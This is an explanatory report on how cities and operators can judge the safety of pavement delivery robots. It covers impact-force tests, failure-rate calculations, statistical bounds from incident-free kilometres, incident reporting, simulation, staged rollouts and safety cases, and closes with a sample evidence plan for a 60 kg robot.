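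The underpass robot had a certified laser scanner. It stopped in time for a black test cylinder, stopped at once when someone pressed the emergency button, and detected the edge of a staircase. The panel did not calculate how reliable these functions were. None of the three tests covered the hazard in the robot's own cleaning route, where it left a passage only about 60 cm wide between itself and the wall as it turned round to start the next lane.

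In the public phase, the panel assessed how well the robots worked and how people got on with them, but did not repeat the safety tests because the robots hadn't changed. Memmesheimer and colleagues also write that testing safety in real scenarios was out of scope. They describe the robots as continuously developed, though, and say that nobody systematically recorded the software versions, which makes it hard to confirm that nothing relevant had changed.

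Identical robots faced different conditions in different places. On the artificial lawn, the park robot mostly missed unfamiliar objects such as cable ties. On real grass in Munich, it missed four out of ten bottle caps, because some had sunk into the grass and others lay where people were standing, so the robot went around the people. The missed bottle caps put nobody at risk, but similar unexpected conditions could also affect a bumper or a camera.

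A day of safety tests in the park might have revealed frequent problems, but it would have revealed nothing about rare injuries. During the controlled phase, the panel had already noticed that the robot sometimes turned so fast that people had to get out of its way quickly. They recorded this under interaction quality rather than safety.

### Measuring the force of impact

Each measuring device is a spring with a force sensor and a layer of damping material that imitates flesh. Svarny and colleagues used one that measures from 20 to 500 newtons, takes 1,000 readings a second and has a certified error of at most 3 newtons.

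The device is precise, but repeated impacts can still differ widely. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an average force of 98 ± 44 newtons across 60 impacts by a robot at 0.4 m/s. The reading depended on how squarely the robot hit the device and on when the stop command took effect. Extra foam on the device also softened the impacts, and the paper estimates that the force would have been about 117 ± 53 newtons without it.

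If the forces were normally distributed, about a third of the impacts without foam would have exceeded the 140-newton limit, even though the average was well below it. A tester who took three measurements would have had about a 30% chance of recording none above the limit.

The result also depends on the mass the test device represents. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* tested a mobile base by following a car-industry procedure, using a falling weight to move a 10 kg dummy leg on a slide. The ISO model assumes 75 kg for the lower leg. The table applies the ISO model to the 60 kg delivery robot hitting a shin at 0.3 m/s.

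| Test leg | Peak force | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, free to slide | 215 N | 260 N |
| 75 kg, free to slide | 424 N | 260 N |
| Fixed to a wall | 569 N | 130 N for sustained contact |

At the same speed, the same robot passes with the light leg but fails with the heavy one. With the fixed leg, the force exceeds the range of the device that Svarny and colleagues used. A city therefore can't learn much from a report that gives only a force and a speed.

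### Calculating the failure rate

Dangerous hardware failures are too rare to measure on one robot, so the maker calculates their rate from data on the parts. In the simplest case, every part has to work for the robot to stop, so the maker adds their failure rates. If the scanner fails dangerously 0.1 times in a million hours, the controller 0.1 times and the brakes 0.3 times (all invented figures), the stopping function fails dangerously 0.5 times in a million hours, which is within performance level d.

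Makers can lower the total by adding a second channel that takes over when the first fails. The calculation then assumes that both rarely fail at once. An assessor has to check the reasons for that assumption, which did not hold for the three sensors at the Chicago bus shelter.

An assessor can check the calculation anywhere, since it depends on documents and parts.

### What a clean record shows

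Operating records from public spaces cover what the tests leave out, because the robots were moving among real people. But robots must travel a very long distance before those records can show that serious injuries are rare.

If serious injuries happen independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre, the chance of having none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). If r were 3/n, this chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. An operator whose robots have travelled n kilometres without a serious injury can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

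Showing that robots cause fewer than one serious injury per 10 million kilometres takes 30 million kilometres without a serious injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each drive 30 km a day would need 1,000 days to cover that distance. The target isn't especially strict, since at that rate the fleet would still seriously injure about one person a year.

According to *Certified Control* (2021), self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill people no more often than human drivers, who do so about once every 100 million miles.

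The same bound explains why makers calculate hardware failure rates. Showing that hardware meets the upper limit of performance level d would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for one robot running day and night.

If injuries do occur, the operator needs more distance to support the same claim:

| Serious injuries so far | Distance needed to show fewer than one per 10 million km |
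|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million km |
| 1 | 47 million km |
| 2 | 63 million km |
| 3 | 78 million km |
| 5 | 105 million km |

Published records fall far short of these distances. In Chicago, Coco and Serve together drove nearly 30,000 miles (48,000 km) on pavements in 2025 and reported a handful of safety incidents, according to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. In one, a man said he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches. Serve said he had walked away without visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

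If that was the only injury, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 10,000 km and one in 940,000 km. If none of the incidents counts as a serious injury, the record shows only that such injuries happen less than once in 16,000 km. At their 2025 pace, the two companies would need more than 600 years to cover 30 million km in Chicago. Coco's larger total of more than a million miles would, even with no serious injuries, show only that they happen less than about once in 540,000 km.

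The operator also has to define which injuries it counts. If it counted only people the robot touched, it would record no injuries from the Tallinn bus crash.

### Using other evidence to need fewer kilometres

The 3/n bound leaves out all evidence from before the robot was deployed, such as brake test results. Bayesian methods can use this evidence to set a prior degree of confidence, then update it with each kilometre travelled.

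*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes a cautious method that uses only the beliefs an assessor can justify before testing. In one example, an assessor who is already 90% confident that a system meets its engineering goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support a modest claim, whereas the classical method requires two to three times as many. If the assessor starts out less confident, the cautious method can require more miles than the classical one. An assessor using the cautious method also cannot conclude from a failure-free record that the system is better than its goal.

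A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), applies the method to cases where deaths have already occurred. In those cases, the method requires considerably more miles than the classical calculation, and the paper defends this on grounds of public safety.

The method is attractive because the calculation can include evidence from bench tests and proofs. Its weak point is the initial 90% confidence. A maker can test brakes and prove that a controller stops in time, but neither supports 90% confidence about how toddlers will behave around the robot. For a pavement robot, prior confidence seems justified for the hardware, but much less so for the overall injury rate.

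### Changes in software and routes

The 3/n bound also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that any code change resets the count to zero, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new kind of failure.

Throwing away all the earlier kilometres seems too strict for small changes. Serve's update for bus shelters, for example, probably doesn't affect how its robots brake elsewhere. It would also discourage companies from fixing faults. A reasonable compromise is to count each old kilometre as a fraction of a new one. If an assessor counts them at a tenth, 30 million old kilometres are worth 3 million, and the operator needs 27 million more. The assessor has no data to show whether a tenth is right, so the fraction should be settled before the update.

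A new route has a similar effect. In December 2026, Serve extended its service to three areas on Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. The kilometres its robots have driven elsewhere in the city provide some evidence about the new streets, but the pavements, kerbs and crossings may be different. Even a change that makes robots safer can leave a gap in the record. After the Tallinn crash, Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record, so they collected no further evidence about it during that time.

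Companies can also collect kilometres where little can go wrong. *On a Formal Model* calls driving on empty roads "low value", and much the same is true of running a robot on an empty pavement. The remedy is to report kilometres by type of place. If 1% of a fleet's driving is near schools, 30 million incident-free kilometres include only 300,000 there. That is enough to show an incident rate below one in 100,000 km near schools, a limit a hundred times weaker than the one for the whole fleet.

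Some failures affect many robots at once. In late summer 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station in Chicago clustered together and clogged a pavement. The company blamed a deployment error that made them all reroute at the same time (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). If a faulty update can stop a whole fleet, the risk of such failures should be measured per update rather than per kilometre. Fifty updates without a mass failure show only that fewer than about 6% of updates cause one.

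### Incident reporting

A record with no reported serious injuries is weaker evidence of safety if some injuries go unreported. If injured people or operators report only half of serious injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and the distance needed to show the same level of safety rises from 30 million to 60 million kilometres.

Chicago's permits require companies to report injuries related to their robots, according to CBS News. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) notes that residents had submitted more than 350 incident reports to a petition's website by 8 December 2025, while the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents for the whole year. The two counts don't contradict each other, since many residents probably reported blocked pavements, and a company may not learn that someone tripped after its robot had driven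 on. But the gap is wide enough that a city should not rely on either source alone.

Databases built from news stories have their own errors. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) is an AI-generated summary that lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the accompanying explanation states that the article reports no realised harm. It also calls the delivery robots humanoid. The injuries closely match those of the cyclist hit in Jersey City in October 2025, so it is unclear whether this was a second accident. Anyone calculating a rate from such entries could count the same accident twice or miss it.

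Even when an accident is public knowledge, the company may hold the best evidence. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reports that the robot left before the police arrived, and the company, Starship, based its reply on its own telemetry. A rule giving investigators access to this data would settle disputes like this one.

Daily Baltic mentions that another delivery robot in Tallinn hit the wheel of a turning bus in April 2020, without injuring anyone. A good reporting system would have recorded that as a near miss and prompted someone to ask how robots and buses share crossings.

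Near misses are valuable mainly because they are common. On the campus in Arizona, there was about one dangerous conflict in every 75 passes. At that rate, an operator could tell within weeks whether a new warning sound had reduced them. But nobody knows how many such conflicts occur for each serious injury, and the ratio may differ between students and frail pedestrians, so a drop in near misses is encouraging but can't be converted into an injury rate.

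### Simulation

Engineers can run a simulator for billions of kilometres, repeat the test after every code change, and use it to search for hazards. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) placed a virtual person in models of six factory workplaces and rewarded it for getting into dangerous contact with the robot.

The virtual person could combine six ways of walking with six postures, which gives 36 actions at each step. Each attempt lasted eight steps of 0.2 seconds, so there were about 2.8 trillion possible sequences. That was far too many to try, so the search algorithm concentrated on those that had come closest to danger. The researchers had deliberately put one safety flaw in each workplace. In 60 runs of up to 320 attempts, the algorithm missed the flaw once, while a random search missed it seven times.

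The same approach could find a gap between a delivery robot's protective fields, or a parking position that traps a wheelchair. But Huck and colleagues say the approach can't replace a thorough hazard analysis, and that a person still has to judge whether each hazard is realistic. They consider only design flaws, not broken parts. Since they planted the flaws themselves, the success rate may not hold for hazards that nobody has thought of.

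Simulation is much less reliable for estimating injury rates, because the results depend on how the simulated people behave, as they did in the HiCrowd tests. To make that behaviour realistic, the developer has to observe real pedestrians, and so still needs records. Simulation can therefore provide good evidence that a hazard exists, but it can't reliably show that none remain.

### Staged deployment

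An operator can start with a few robots on easy routes and add more if nothing goes wrong. Chicago's programme grew roughly this way. Coco began in two neighbourhoods in December 2024, Serve added a much larger area in September 2025, and by spring 2026 about 100 robots were running. The programme ends in May 2027 unless the city council extends it.

Starting with a few robots limits how many people a bad design can hurt and reveals frequent problems early, but it can't reveal rare ones. If 12 robots, the most Boston wants to start with, each drive 30 km a day for 180 days, they cover about 65,000 km. Even if they cause no serious injuries over that distance, the city can rule out only rates above one serious injury in about 22,000 km. If it then allows 1,000 robots based on that record, it could be accepting more than one serious injury a day. The true rate is probably far lower, but the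 first stage would not have shown that.

The early stages also test robots on passers-by who never agreed to take part. The best answer is for the operator to do every test it can elsewhere first, so that people on the street are exposed only to the remaining uncertainty. The operator should also publish, before each stage begins, what would make it stop. Otherwise it can easily dismiss each accident as a rare case and keep expanding.

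### Safety cases

A safety case brings all this evidence together in one argument. In it, the developer makes a claim, for example that the robot is acceptably safe on certain streets, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and aimed mainly at self-driving road vehicles. It calls for a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and for the developer to keep measuring after launch whether the assumptions still hold. It sets no required injury rate or stopping distance.

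This format suits pavement robots because no single standard covers them. It would also have exposed a gap in the German trials by requiring evidence that the robots used in the public phase were the ones that had passed the safety tests. Without software versions, there is little such evidence.

The main objection to a safety case is that the developer writes it, chooses its claims and usually pays the assessor. The developer can easily cover brakes at length and barely mention children. A city also needs staff who can judge whether a long argument is a strong one, and many cities have none. A public summary that lists every assumption would help, because residents are often the first to know when an assumption is false.

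### A sample plan for a 60 kg pavement robot

The robot in this plan has the same brakes and response time as the earlier examples, and a safety scanner with a 4-metre protective field. So that it can stop for someone running at 4 m/s, it drives at no more than 1.2 m/s on level ground and 0.6 m/s downhill, in every mode including remote control. It stays off ice and slopes steeper than 10%.

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence | What it leaves out |
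|---|---|---|---|
| On level ground, the loaded robot stops within 0.6 m of a person entering the field | Test | Ten stops for each combination of load, slope and surface | Wear, unexpected ice |
| The scanner detects a standing five-year-old 4 m away | Test | 59 detections in a row with a dark, child-sized test piece | Children lying down, white canes, missed detections rarer than 5% |
| Contact with a shin at 0.18 m/s stays under 260 N | Test | 59 impacts on a device with a 75 kg leg | Trapped legs, children, faster contact |
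| The stopping function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | Record | Failure data for each part, combined by calculation | Software errors |
| The robot is at rest before anyone approaching at up to 4 m/s reaches it | Proof | A machine-checked model, using the measured braking and response time | People the scanner misses |
| Nobody approaches faster than 4 m/s | Assumption | None before launch | Cyclists, e-scooters, fast runners |
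| A wheelchair can always get past | Record | A survey of each route, repeated monthly | Bins and bicycles between surveys |
| The robot crosses only on green and never stops on the road | Test, then record | Trials at every crossing by day and night, then logs | New lights or adverts, motor failure |
| A person the robot nudges keeps their balance | Assumption | No suitable test for children or frail people | Most of the people at greatest risk |
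| Fewer than one serious injury per 10 million km | Assumption at launch, record later | 30 million clean kilometres, by type of place | Unreported injuries, later changes |

An independent laboratory could do the tests in a few weeks, and an assessor could check the calculation and the proof at a desk. The proof relies on the test measurements, so a failed brake test also invalidates the proof. Every software update would require repeating at least the tests it could affect.

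The operator can learn how often the safety rules' assumptions fail without waiting for an injury. For example, if the rules assume that nobody approaches faster than 4 m/s, the robot can log every faster approach that its sensors detect. If a fleet logs 50 in its first 1,000 hours, the assumption fails about once every 20 hours, and the operator should move the route away from the cycle lane or slow the robots down.
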